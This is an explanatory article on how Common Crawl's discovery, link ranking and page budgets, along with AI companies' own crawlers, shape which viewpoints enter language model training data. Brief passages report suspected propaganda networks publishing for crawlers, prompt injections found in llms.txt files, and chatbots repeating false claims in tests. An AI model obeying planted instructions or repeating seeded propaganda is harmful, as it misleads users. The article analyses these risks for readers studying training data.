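# How web crawler design affects which viewpoints reach language model training data

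## From web page to training text

A web crawler is a program that automatically requests web pages, stores them and follows their links to find more. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them to gather training text. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, called its pretraining corpus, much of which comes from the public web.

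A crawler cannot fetch the whole web, so its rules for finding, ranking, requesting and reading pages determine which text is available to a developer before anyone judges what the pages contain. Most public evidence about these rules concerns one archive, Common Crawl, because AI companies publish little about their own crawlers.

### The steps of a crawl

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that publishes a large free sample of the web about once a month. Its crawler, CCBot, illustrates the first six steps below. The model's developer carries out the last two.

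1. Find addresses. The crawler keeps a database of known web addresses (URLs) and adds to it from the links on pages and from sitemaps, files in which a site lists its own pages. Common Crawl's database, the CrawlDB, held about 25 billion URLs in August 2023.
2. Choose among them. One crawl has room for only a fraction of the list. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a score for how few link steps separate a site from the other sites that can reach it.
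3. Check permission. The crawler reads the site's robots.txt, a file in which the site tells named crawlers which pages they may request.
4. Fetch. The crawler requests the page, and the site's server returns the page or an error. CCBot waits a few seconds between requests to the same site and slows down if the server shows signs of strain.
5. Store. Common Crawl saves the server's full response, which is nearly always HTML code. It keeps few images or PDFs.
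6. Extract text. Software strips out the code and leaves plain text. The text is a small part of the haul: in the August 2026 crawl the compressed text files came to 5.84 tebibytes, against 84.78 for the raw responses.
7. Filter. Developers remove what they do not want, such as duplicates, menus, pornography and languages that the model is not meant to handle.
8. Train. The model learns from whatever remains.

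A page lost at one step is missing from all the later ones, so filtering cannot recover a newspaper that the crawler never requested. Developers can get the text elsewhere, and many do add Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to their web text. But text from ordinary news sites, blogs and forums usually reaches the training data through the crawl.

### Common Crawl and the "copy of the internet"

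Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after several years at Google. Elbaz worried that Google's store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and wanted researchers and small companies to have the kind of web data that only search engines held. Training AI was not the aim, and for most of the organisation's history its users were mainly researchers in various fields. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the archive now exceeds 10 petabytes and the organisation has about 18 staff.

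The latest crawl, from November 2026, holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content, Common Crawl reports. That is somewhat less than the three to five billion URLs per crawl that were usual between 2017 and 2023. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, an average of about 65 pages per domain. The number per domain varies widely because CCBot takes more pages from sites with high scores. Only 0.7 billion of the August URLs were new to the archive, so CCBot had visited about two thirds of the addresses before. A developer who combines several monthly crawls therefore gains less variety than one would expect from the page counts.

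*A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, by Mozilla Foundation researcher Stefan Baack, is the fullest outside account of how Common Crawl works. Baack interviewed its director and main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each, and read mailing-list threads, slides and older interviews with the founder. The study gives a good account of what the staff intend and how they describe the process, but it does not independently measure the crawl. It covers practice between 2017 and 2023.

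The people who run Common Crawl prefer to call it a sample of the web, though commentators often describe it as a copy of the internet. The engineer told Baack that the claim to hold the entire web is "absolutely not true", and that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of URLs known to exist. The organisation has encouraged the description of the crawl as a copy. On its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it gives its mission as "providing a copy of the Internet", then further down calls the dataset "a sample of the web".

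The crawls miss web pages for several reasons. The CrawlDB omits many of the URLs the crawler finds, and each monthly crawl covers only part of the CrawlDB. CCBot never copies an entire site, so even Wikipedia is only partly included. Some large sites, including Facebook, block the crawler. The crawls also miss pages that appear and disappear between one crawl and the next.

Common Crawl also deliberately keeps its crawls small. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach "lower ranked pages" and bring in more junk. This affects which viewpoints are included because the ranking is based on links, so an obscure site is treated as probable junk before anyone has read it.

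The director called the archive an "academic sampling of the web". In statistics, a sample comes from a known population, but nobody knows the full population of web pages. The director described the web as "practically infinite" and doubted that anyone could define a comprehensive crawl. The engineer still thought the crawl was "reasonably representative", but admitted to understanding the web less every year. Baack reports no measurement to support that confidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one without some idea of the web's size.

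Common Crawl does not select pages by content, except to filter out spam. The director argued that users should do their own sorting, because a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in some country needs the hate speech to be in the data. Baack concludes that Common Crawl's influence on language models depends mostly on how it decides what to crawl and on the limitations of that process.

### How much models depend on it

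Common Crawl became central to AI through GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and later adapted into the first ChatGPT. More than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in GPT-3's training data came from filtered Common Crawl text. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) examined 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them (64%) had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. The share may be higher, because the developers of several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, disclosed too little to tell.

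BigScience, an international project that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included Common Crawl text partly because earlier models had used it and leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with them.

Those numbers are out of date. The 64% that Common Crawl still displays near the top of its *About* page describes models that are at least three years old. The best evidence for current models comes from the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and OpenAI made the same disclosure for the earlier GPT-5.2. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl. Apertus 1.5, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), uses FineWeb-2,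 a multilingual corpus filtered from Common Crawl.

Frontier developers still use Common Crawl, but the amount is unknown. GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 10 trillion text tokens, which OpenAI drew from public datasets, its own crawler, partners, users of its products and text generated by other models. OpenAI does not say what share came from each source. The 80% figure for GPT-3 should not be applied to such a different mixture, and nothing public rules out a Common Crawl share of 50% or of 1%.

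The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has been grading these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes most providers for naming Common Crawl without stating which crawls they used. Without that information, outsiders cannot look up which pages a model might have been trained on. By December 2026, the group had found 80 summaries and 46 models without one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

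### The companies' own crawlers

The large AI companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages that may go into training, and separate crawlers for search and user requests. Anthropic divides the work similarly and uses ClaudeBot for training. Meta uses Meta-ExternalAgent to collect pages for both training models and improving products.

Publishers can use a robots.txt label called Google-Extended to tell Google whether the content it crawls may help train its Gemini models, according to Search Engine Journal, which cites Google's documentation. A publisher that wants to stay in Google's search results but out of Gemini's training has to use this label, because blocking Google's ordinary crawler would also affect search.

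OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish documentation that explains to people who run websites what each crawler is for, how to recognise it and how to block it. Anthropic also says that ClaudeBot does not bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. The companies do not explain in these pages how they find sites, how they rank them, how many pages they take from each or how often they return, although these details would reveal a slant.

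The European summaries were meant to fill part of this gap. The template calls for a list of the top 10% of the domains each provider scraped, with a lighter rule for small companies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. As of August 2026, AIAL had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed categories instead, including research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". News outlets are not a listed category, though the vaguer categories could include them. OpenAI also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of it presumably came from someone else's crawl.

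Findings about Common Crawl therefore apply only partly to private crawlers. A site that is hard for CCBot to read may well be hard for GPTBot too, since both crawl the same web. But outsiders cannot check whether GPTBot also favours sites that many others link to.

### Viewpoints and their proxies

For the purpose of studying crawls, a viewpoint is the political, national or cultural standpoint that shapes which facts a writer selects and how the writer judges them. Researchers can't measure this directly across billions of pages, so they use imperfect proxies that each leave something out, usually labels applied to a whole site or language.

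The most familiar label is an outlet's political leaning. Raters place a news site on a scale from left to right, based on either its articles or the politics of the people who read and share it. The label applies to everything on the site, including guest columns from the other side, news agency reports and sports results. A score based on the audience measures the politics of the readers, which may differ from those of the writers. The scales also tend to follow the politics of one country, often the United States, and they leave most of the web unrated, since few people rate blogs, forums or community newsletters.

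Factual ratings measure how reliable an outlet's reporting is. They matter because a crawl that favours careful outlets will differ from one that favours sloppy ones, but they are at best an indirect guide to viewpoint. Two newspapers with equally good records can support opposite parties, and a newspaper can be accurate in every sentence while covering only its opponents' scandals.

The label "state-controlled" applies to outlets whose editorial line a government directs. It misses private outlets that follow the official line because they depend on government advertising or fear losing a licence, as well as state news copy that other sites reprint under their own names. Classifying by ownership or funding alone includes too many outlets, since some public broadcasters take state money and still criticise the government.

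Software can detect the language of nearly any page, rated or not, but language is a crude guide to viewpoint. A government and its exiled critics usually write in the same language, and English pages come from Lagos and Delhi as well as London. Baack notes that multilingual sites tend to serve their English version to Common Crawl's US-based crawler, so an English page in the archive may belong to a publisher who writes mainly in another language.

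### What skew means

Once pages carry labels, a researcher can count them. Skew is the difference between a group's share of the crawl or corpus and its share of a stated reference population, meaning the set of sites, pages, readers or speakers that serves as the comparison:

skew = share of the crawl − share of the reference population

The result depends heavily on the second term. Suppose a country has 100 news sites, 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning. The right-leaning sites are larger on average, so readers split their time evenly between the two groups. If 60% of the news pages in a crawl come from left-leaning sites, the crawl matches the mix of sites exactly but skews 10 percentage points to the left relative to reading time.

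Counting sites gives a hobbyist's page the same weight as a national broadcaster, while counting readers treats today's audiences as the standard, so neither comparison is correct in general. Comparing languages by their number of speakers includes people who publish little or nothing online, so the result combines inequality already on the web with any the crawler adds. To isolate the crawler's contribution, a researcher would need a list of every page it could have fetched. No such list exists, and the available substitutes, such as directories of news sites, traffic rankings and population figures, are partial.

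## Finding pages: seeds, links and sitemaps

A crawler can request only pages whose addresses it has, so Common Crawl cannot archive a site that is missing from all its sources of addresses, however good or popular the site is.

### Three sources of addresses

The most detailed public figures come from Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a talk that one of the organisation's engineers gave to language researchers. Each crawl drew its candidates from three sources:

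- About 4 billion addresses came from links on pages in the previous crawl.
- About 1.5 billion came from a shallow side crawl. It started from 40 million home pages and ran nine rounds of fetching pages and following their links, all in one day.
- About 4 billion came from 20 million sitemaps.

All three are samples. An average crawl at the time contained more than 500 billion links to more than 25 billion different URLs, so the 4 billion in the first group were less than a sixth of the URLs the crawler had found. Chance and rank both affect which URLs get in, as Nagel explained in a reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Each site also has a limit, and the database drops any URL that the crawler has not come across for 13 months.

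The method had barely changed by October 2024. Nagel, replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, mentioned only minor adjustments to weights and thresholds and described the result as a stratified sample. The crawler treats each registered domain as a separate group and takes more addresses from domains with a higher link-based rank.

All three sources start from sites that Common Crawl has already found. The links come from pages it fetched last time. It picks the home pages and sitemaps with the help of its web graph, which it builds from its own crawls to map which sites link to which. A new site therefore usually gets in because a site already in the sample links to it.

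Crawlers also don't visit every site they find. Common Crawl's web graph for June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains, more than three times as many as its August crawl reached. Many of the unvisited domains are probably dead or empty, but some must be real sites that the crawler had found but didn't visit.

### How the crawler uses sitemaps

A site announces its sitemap with a line in its robots.txt file. The German newspaper *Die Zeit*, for example, gives the location of a sitemap index, a file that lists other sitemaps. CCBot can use any sitemap announced this way, but it does not read them all. According to Nagel's talk, it always samples the sitemaps or home pages of top-ranked domains, but only sometimes those of lower-ranked domains.

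The crawler has to sample because some sites list more pages than a whole crawl can hold. Nagel gave the example of Google Plus, Google's former social network, in a reply to Kempf (2021) in *Is there an easy way to get a count of URLs*. Its sitemap index led to 2.5 billion URLs, more than all the pages in the November 2026 crawl.

The earliest version of this sampling heavily favoured prominent sites. According to Common Crawl's *September 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2016), the organisation took the 150,000 highest-ranked sitemaps and accepted up to 200,000 new URLs from each of the top 5,000, but no more than 5,000 from most of the others. The later expansion to 20 million sitemaps brought in far more sites.

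Even so, most sites contribute no URLs through sitemaps. Nagel told Behrendt in January 2022 that sitemaps supplied URLs from about 12 million domains, while the crawler visited more than 30 million (Behrendt, 2022, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*). Some of the remaining sites have no sitemap, and the crawler presumably skipped the sitemaps of others. Sitemaps are also not always up to date. Greg Lindahl, Common Crawl's chief technology officer, remarked in a post on its blog (Common Crawl, 2026) that some websites have sitemaps and "some of those sitemaps are actually accurate".

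The closest evidence on which publishers have good sitemaps concerns robots.txt, since a site without that file has nowhere to announce a sitemap to CCBot. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found a valid robots.txt on 96.4% of the news sites that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable and 73.8% of those it considers sources of misinformation. Across the web, the figure was about 56% in late 2023, according to *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024).

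So about a quarter of the misinformation sites could not point CCBot to a sitemap, against fewer than one in 25 of the reputable ones. This suggests that sitemaps help established newsrooms more than fringe publishers, but the evidence comes from robots.txt files, and many sites that have one don't list a sitemap in it. A publisher's size may also matter less than expected. WordPress and other popular publishing software generate sitemaps automatically, so a one-person blog can have a better sitemap than a local newspaper with an ageing, custom-built site. Hand-built and neglected sites are likely to be at a disadvantage, whatever their politics.

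Even a good sitemap doesn't get every page crawled. A marketing consultant writing in Search Engine Journal checked a personal site and found that the July crawl included 42 of the 97 pages in the site's sitemap. One article had appeared in only one of the previous 12 crawls, and CCBot had found it through a link in a newsletter.

### What the crawler cannot find

When a site's robots.txt forbids a page, CCBot does not read it and so cannot follow its links. *Die Zeit* keeps crawlers out of its comment threads, so CCBot cannot find a blog through readers' recommendations there. The effect is much larger for Facebook, which blocks CCBot altogether. A political movement whose supporters write blogs therefore leaves far more links for the crawler to follow than one whose supporters share links in Facebook groups.

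Common Crawl does not use links marked "nofollow" to find pages. Site owners add this label mainly to stop search engines from treating a link as an endorsement. Wikipedia puts it on links to outside sites, and many forums and comment sections do the same to discourage spam. A small publication can therefore have dozens of citations in Wikipedia without any of them leading CCBot to it. Common Crawl may ignore the label in future, but only for finding pages.

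Some communities have sites that link mainly to one another. If no page in the previous crawl links to any of them, CCBot cannot find them. Their sitemaps don't help, because the crawler finds sitemaps through a site's robots.txt, which it can read only if it already knows about the site. Sites in minority languages are especially likely to be missed, since few outsiders can read them and fewer link to them. No one can use the crawl itself to count the sites it misses for this reason.

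### From blekko's list to automated discovery

Until 2012, Common Crawl used a crawler built in-house, which ranked pages by their links. The search engine blekko then donated its ranking data for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. Blekko employed human editors to fight spam, and Common Crawl's announcement (2012) presented the data as a way to avoid spam, pornography and pages engineered to rank highly in search results. From 2013, Common Crawl used a new crawler, based on the open-source program Nutch, which mostly fetched addresses from blekko's list instead of finding pages itself.

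IBM bought blekko in 2015 and the updates stopped. Common Crawl kept using the old list, as its data scientist Stephen Merity told Meusel (2015) in *Crawling Strategy of newer Crawls*. In the same discussion, user Christian Buck complained that crawls based on blekko's data leaned much more towards English than the 2012 crawl.

The shares of pages by type of domain in Common Crawl's *by year and continent* fit that complaint:

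| Share of pages (%) | 2012 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2026 (to March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European country domains | 22.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 |
| Asian country domains | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Russia's .ru alone | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| .com and .net | 61.3 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 60.8 | 45.0 |
| .edu (mostly US universities) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| .gov and .mil (US government) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

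Between 2012 and 2013, the share of European country domains fell by about three quarters, and .ru almost disappeared. The shares of American universities and government bodies rose about fivefold. The list may not explain all of this, because Common Crawl replaced its crawling software at the same time, and .com covers sites from every country. But the web did not change that much in a year, so nearly all of the shift must come from how Common Crawl collected pages.

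FineWeb, a widely used English corpus filtered from Common Crawl, includes crawls going back to 2013, so models trained on it still learn partly from pages that blekko's rankings selected. It is hard to say how good those rankings were. In the 2022 discussion that Behrendt started, Lindahl recalled once having the job at blekko of measuring how good its crawler's choices were, "without any success".

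Common Crawl moved away from the list in 2016, one source at a time. Common Crawl's *August 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2016) reports that adding 50 million hosts (server names, several of which can belong to one domain) from another project's ranking increased the number of hosts in the crawl by 50% and the number of domains by 35%. Two months later, a company called webxtrakt donated 14 million European domain names, including French, German and Polish ones (Common Crawl, *October 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2016). The donation must explain some of Europe's recovery in the table, but it can't explain why Japan's .jp rose from 0.14% of pages in 2015 to 2.1% in 2017, because it didn't include .jp domains.

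By autumn 2017, most new URLs came from automated discovery. In one crawl, Common Crawl added 300 million URLs from sitemaps, 500 million from a side crawl and 200 million from links in the previous month's pages. Individual choices still had some influence, since the side crawl also started from a list of university domains one user had put together.

### Seeds from speakers

Automated discovery did not remove the bias towards English. According to its release notes, Common Crawl tried adding URLs in 130 less-represented languages in 2019, but that July these numbered 2 million, compared with 900 million from sitemaps and news feeds. Common Crawl (2024) later acknowledged that its data had "always been biased towards English content" and launched the Web Languages project, in which speakers of other languages submit addresses of sites they know. Common Crawl adds these to the starting points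 of its side crawl.

The project is small so far. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed and Common Crawl had added just over 4,700 URLs, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). By comparison, the side crawl described in 2023 started from 40 million home pages. This understates the project's potential, because a good seed can lead to many further sites. However, a few enthusiasts can also decide which sites represent a language. Native speakers still needed to check 42 of the language lists. Common Crawl's detection software cannot recognise some languages, including Cornish and Sardinian, so its language statistics cannot be used to tell whether the seeds worked for those languages.

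In 2026, the Qatar Computing Research Institute made a much larger contribution, donating a list of 30,000 Arabic domains. Common Crawl cut the list to 18,200, as described in its *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026). Ten native speakers from across the region had each rated the quality of 3,000 domains, based on 20 articles per domain, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o had also assessed the domains. Common Crawl removed those that the speakers had marked as low quality or worse, as well as those that GPT-4o had rejected. It later removed 801 more that no longer seemed to contain Arabic.

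This is a departure for an organisation that otherwise selects by links and leaves judgements about content to its users. The model was also erratic in the middle of the scale, rejecting 28.9% of the domains that people had rated medium quality but only 23.4% of those they had rated low. Common Crawl chose to be cautious and dropped the rejected domains anyway. The model could guess a country for only about a quarter of the domains, so it is unclear how the list divides between, say, Egyptian and Saudi publishers, who may have very different views of regional politics.

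The Arabic list is useful mainly for bringing back sites that Common Crawl once visited but has not captured recently. It adds few unknown sites, since the researchers extracted it from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives. Of the 19,001 domains left after the quality checks, only 46% appeared in the three most recent crawls.

### Publishing for crawlers

A publisher that understands how crawlers find pages can get more of its text collected by listing every page in a sitemap, linking its sites to one another, and spreading the text over many domains, each of which has its own page limit. Common Crawl does not check whether the text is true or whether anyone reads it.

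The best-measured example is ordinary link spam. In October 2017 the crawler collected 56 million pages, or 1.5% of that crawl, from a cluster of 70,000 spam domains, according to Nagel's talk. Links pointed to 320,000 such domains, with 2.5 billion subdomains in total. Common Crawl responded by limiting the subdomains it visits per domain and by looking for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. Those checks catch crude link farms but would probably miss a propaganda operation that runs a few hundred sites with normal-looking articles. A low rank would still limit how many pages CCBot took from each site.

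The Pravda network is the best-known suspected operation of this kind. Its websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. They publish a great deal but have few human readers, and some researchers suspect that they are meant for crawlers and chatbots. Translation may also help the text get through later filtering, because software that removes duplicates doesn't usually match an article with its translation.

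Businesses now pursue the same goal openly. Common Crawl has published guides for marketers who want their content in AI training data, and it reports that search marketers use its site rankings to judge how visible they are to AI. Some site owners write directly for models in a file called llms.txt. *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that Common Crawl looked for these files at about 6.6 million possible addresses in its July 2026 crawl and collected 584,107. A plugin had produced two thirds of them, and a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them.

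None of this proves that bulk publishing changes what a model learns. Evidence about training data has to come from examining the data itself. A 2023 analysis cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found propaganda and conspiracy sites in C4, a corpus that Google filtered from Common Crawl. That finding doesn't show that the publishers were targeting crawlers or that the pages affected any model.

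Tests of chatbots are a different kind of evidence. In a 2025 test by the rating company NewsGuard, also cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 28% of responses from 11 leading models contained false information when testers prompted them with known false claims. A chatbot may repeat a claim because it learned it in training, found it through a live web search, or picked it up from the question. When a chatbot cites a Pravda page as a source, it most likely found the page through live search, which can pick up an article published that morning. Anyone can look up a suspect domain in the public index of each Common Crawl crawl, but outsiders have no such index for the companies' private crawlers.

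## Ranking sites and setting page budgets

Common Crawl has many times more addresses on record than one crawl can hold, so it has to prioritize them. Since 2017 it has done this mainly by using links. According to Nagel, it uses three monthly crawls to map which domains link to which, scores every domain on the map, and uses the scores to set priorities for the next three crawls. It archives more pages from sites with higher scores.

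### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

Common Crawl publishes two scores for each domain and steers mainly by harmonic centrality. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it like this:

H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other sites y

Here d(y, x) is the fewest links a reader must follow to get from site y to site x. A site one link away adds 1 to x's score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds 0. Only routes towards x count, so a site can't raise its score by linking to others.

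PageRank, which Google's founders devised for their search engine, weights each link by the score of the site it comes from:

PR(x) = 0.15 / n + 0.85 × sum of PR(y) / L(y) over all sites y that link to x

In this formula, n is the number of sites, L(y) is the number of sites that y links to, and 0.85 is the usual value of the damping factor. A site's PageRank is roughly the share of time a reader would spend there if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random site.

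Suppose sites A, B, C and D all link to a portal, P, which links to a newspaper, N. Site E links to a forum, F. There are no other links. The newspaper is one step from P and two steps from A, B, C and D, so its harmonic centrality is 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3. For PageRank, let a site with no incoming links score 1. The portal then scores 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.4, and the newspaper scores 1 + 0.85 × 4.4 = 4.74.

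| Site | Harmonic centrality | PageRank | PageRank if P links to ten newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal P | 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Newspaper N | 3 | 4.74 | 1.37 |
| Forum F | 1 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The two measures rank different sites first, but both place the forum far behind, and neither depends on what the sites publish. The last column shows what happens if the portal links to ten newspapers instead of one. The portal's PageRank is split among them, so each falls below the forum, but their harmonic centrality stays at 3. A national directory that lists thousands of local newspapers therefore helps each of them much more under Common Crawl's system than it would under PageRank.

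The choice of measure also affects how real sites rank. In the 2022 rankings that Nagel presented, Stanford University was 78th among all domains by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank. Brigham Young University was 394th and 2,736th. All 26 .edu domains on Nagel's slide ranked higher by harmonic centrality, partly because the slide lists the top .edu domains by that measure.

Common Crawl counts links of every kind. Its first in-house graph included purely technical links, such as those to web fonts and JavaScript libraries (Common Crawl, 2017). A link also counts the same whether the writer recommends a site or denounces it, so a fact-checker who links to a conspiracy site helps raise that site's rank.

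A site can have a rank without being in the archive. Facebook is among the highest-ranked domains because sites across the web link to it, even though it blocks CCBot. Links on Facebook, or on any other site that CCBot doesn't visit, have no effect on the ranking. In the 2017 graph, Common Crawl had recently crawled only 65 million of the 385 million hosts and knew the rest only from links. In the latest graph, 74% of 250.6 million hosts have no outgoing links, according to Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs September, October, and November 2026* (2026). Some of these hosts don't link to other sites or return only errors, but CCBot has not crawled others. The ranking of the whole web therefore depends on links from the minority of sites that CCBot crawls.

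The graph can also change a lot between editions. Vaughan (2026) announced in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* that the February edition had 12.4 billion links between 288.6 million hosts. By November, the graph had 2.2 billion links. The web can't have lost four fifths of its links in nine months, so most of the drop must come from how Common Crawl collects or counts them. A site's rank could change for the same reason, even if nobody added or removed a link to it.

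### From ranks to page budgets

Common Crawl turns each domain's rank into a page budget, the greatest number of pages the crawler will take from that domain in one crawl. In 2022 the limit was 35 million URLs for the top domains. It was 1,000 for domains below rank 64 million and for those the crawler had not seen before. Nagel describes the limits in between only as a "log distribution". One reading is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes:

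budget = 35,000,000 / rank^0.582

| Rank | Budget on this reading (URLs) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000,000 |
| 1,000 | about 630,000 |
| 1 million | about 11,000 |
| 64 million | 1,000 |

Each tenfold drop in rank cuts the budget by about three quarters. If Common Crawl had used PageRank instead, Stanford's budget would have been less than half as large.

These figures are ceilings, and most sites fall far below them. On the same reading, the budgets of the top 64 million domains add up to about 150 billion URLs, while the crawler's list for one crawl held about 4 billion at the time. Many sites don't have 1,000 pages. For most of the others, the number of pages listed depends on how many score high enough individually.

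Common Crawl also limits the number of URLs per host and the number of subdomains per domain. In 2022 even a top domain could contribute at most 150,000 URLs from one host, so it needed at least 234 hosts to use its full budget. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles on its main host, so less than 3% of them could enter a single crawl. The much smaller Malayalam Wikipedia supplied about 30,000 pages to a crawl in late 2022, well below the limit. The host limit therefore narrows the gap between large and small languages on sites that give each language its own host.

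The effect on bloggers is harder to judge. The blogging platform Blogspot had about 5.2 million subdomains in 2021, roughly one per blog. CCBot would visit at most 500,000 subdomains of any domain, so fewer than one in ten Blogspot blogs could appear in a given crawl. Bloggers with their own domains don't share a budget with millions of others, but they also don't benefit from Blogspot's rank, which was 24th in the world.

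### Which pages, and how often

Common Crawl calculates harmonic centrality only for whole domains, so a newspaper's score doesn't determine which of its articles the crawler takes. The domain's score is then passed down to its pages, and Nagel's slides mention two ways of doing this. One counts the links to each page. In the other, called OPIC, each page passes its score on to the pages it links to as the crawler works through them. Both methods put pages with many links to them first, so a much-discussed opinion column is more likely to get in than a report on a council meeting in the same newspaper.

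According to Baack, Common Crawl also raises the priority of URLs that are new or that it hasn't fetched for a while, and lowers the priority of those it recently fetched successfully. The minimum score depends on how many pages Common Crawl wants that month, so a page that narrowly misses one crawl may get into a later one.

Despite this adjustment, the crawler spends much of its time on pages it already has. The crawl engineer told Baack in 2023 that around half of the URLs in each crawl had appeared before, partly because domains such as Wikipedia always score high. The share was higher in 2026, at 77% in June by the counts in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and 65% in November according to its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Some increase is natural, because the longer the archive runs, the fewer pages are new to it.

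Repeat visits let researchers follow how pages change, but they are mostly a drawback for training data. By February 2023 the archive held 240 billion captures of 70 billion different URLs, an average of more than three per URL. A developer who combines many crawls without removing duplicates between them gives extra weight to the pages CCBot revisits most, which tend to be on high-ranking sites.

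### Small and isolated communities

Baack argues that automated discovery makes Common Crawl less likely to include content from "digitally marginalized communities", and notes that Google's PageRank has faced similar criticism. The argument is based on popularity bias, the tendency of link rankings to favour sites that already have many links. This bias can reinforce itself, because high-ranking sites supply more pages to the crawl, so the crawler finds more of their links, which raise the scores of the sites they point to.

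Mathematical results support part of this charge. Boldi and Vigna tested eleven measures against three rules they thought any sensible measure should follow. One rule, the size axiom, requires membership of a large enough group of connected sites to outweigh how densely a smaller group links together, and vice versa. Harmonic centrality was the only measure that fully satisfied this axiom, and PageRank failed it.

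Harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl uses, puts a small community that is cut off from the rest of the web at a greater disadvantage than PageRank does, the measure it is usually contrasted with. Imagine 1,000 sites in a small language that all link to one another, and 100,000 sites in a large language that do the same, with no links between the two groups. Harmonic centrality gives each site in the small language a score of 999 and each site in the large one 99,999, while PageRank gives them all the same score. Boldi and Vigna count this sensitivity to group size as a strength of harmonic centrality.

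A single link can change this result. If one site in the large language links to one site in the small language, the second site's harmonic centrality rises from 999 to about 51,000. Its 999 neighbours rise to about 34,300, because they are now two or three links away from every site in the large language. The same link would make almost no difference to PageRank, because the linking site divides its score among 100,000 others. Harmonic centrality therefore penalises isolation much more than small size. A diaspora newspaper or university department that links to minority-language sites can greatly raise the harmonic centrality of a whole community's sites.

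In practice, a link from a prominent site raises a site's harmonic centrality far more than a link from an obscure one, although the measure is often defended as treating all linking sites equally. A direct link from a village blog adds exactly 1 to a site's score, as does a direct link from the BBC. But the BBC's link also brings the site within two steps of every site that links to the BBC, and within three steps of every site that links to those.

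Another defence is that every domain has a budget of at least 1,000 URLs, however low its rank, which is often enough for all of a small site's pages. But this budget doesn't guarantee that a site will be crawled, because the crawler must already know the site's URLs, and they must score above that month's threshold. Each crawl reaches only a minority of the domains in the graph.

Nobody seems to have measured how the ranking affects viewpoints. Common Crawl's *Research Papers* page lists a study of how link graphs could make search rankings more resistant to unreliable news and another on the harmonic centrality of Australian domains, but neither title suggests a comparison of page budgets between left-wing and right-wing sites, or between governments and their critics. Common Crawl publishes the rank of every domain in its graphs, so the data for such a comparison are available. For now,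 theory suggests only that the ranking favours old, much-cited institutions over new or isolated publishers. Whether this helps one political side depends on which side's sites attract more links, which probably differs from country to country.

### Defences against link spam

Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality mainly because spammers find it harder to manipulate. In its 2017 announcement, Common Crawl promised a ranking "with less influence from spam", and the engineer gave Baack the same reason in 2023.

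A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. The largest group of domains that can all reach one another had 30 million members in June 2026, according to Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs April, May, and June 2026* (2026). If an ordinary site is, on average, four steps away from them, its harmonic centrality is at least 7.5 million. Now suppose a spammer sets up 70,000 domains, as many as CCBot visited in the 2017 spam cluster, and points them all at one site. This adds at most 70,000 to that site's harmonic centrality, less than 1% of the ordinary site's total. The same links would raise its PageRank to almost 9,000 times the average.

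Harmonic centrality is a good defence against large numbers of worthless links, but not against a few well-placed ones. A spammer who gets one link from a site inside the large group gains millions of points at once, far more than the 70,000 domains could provide.

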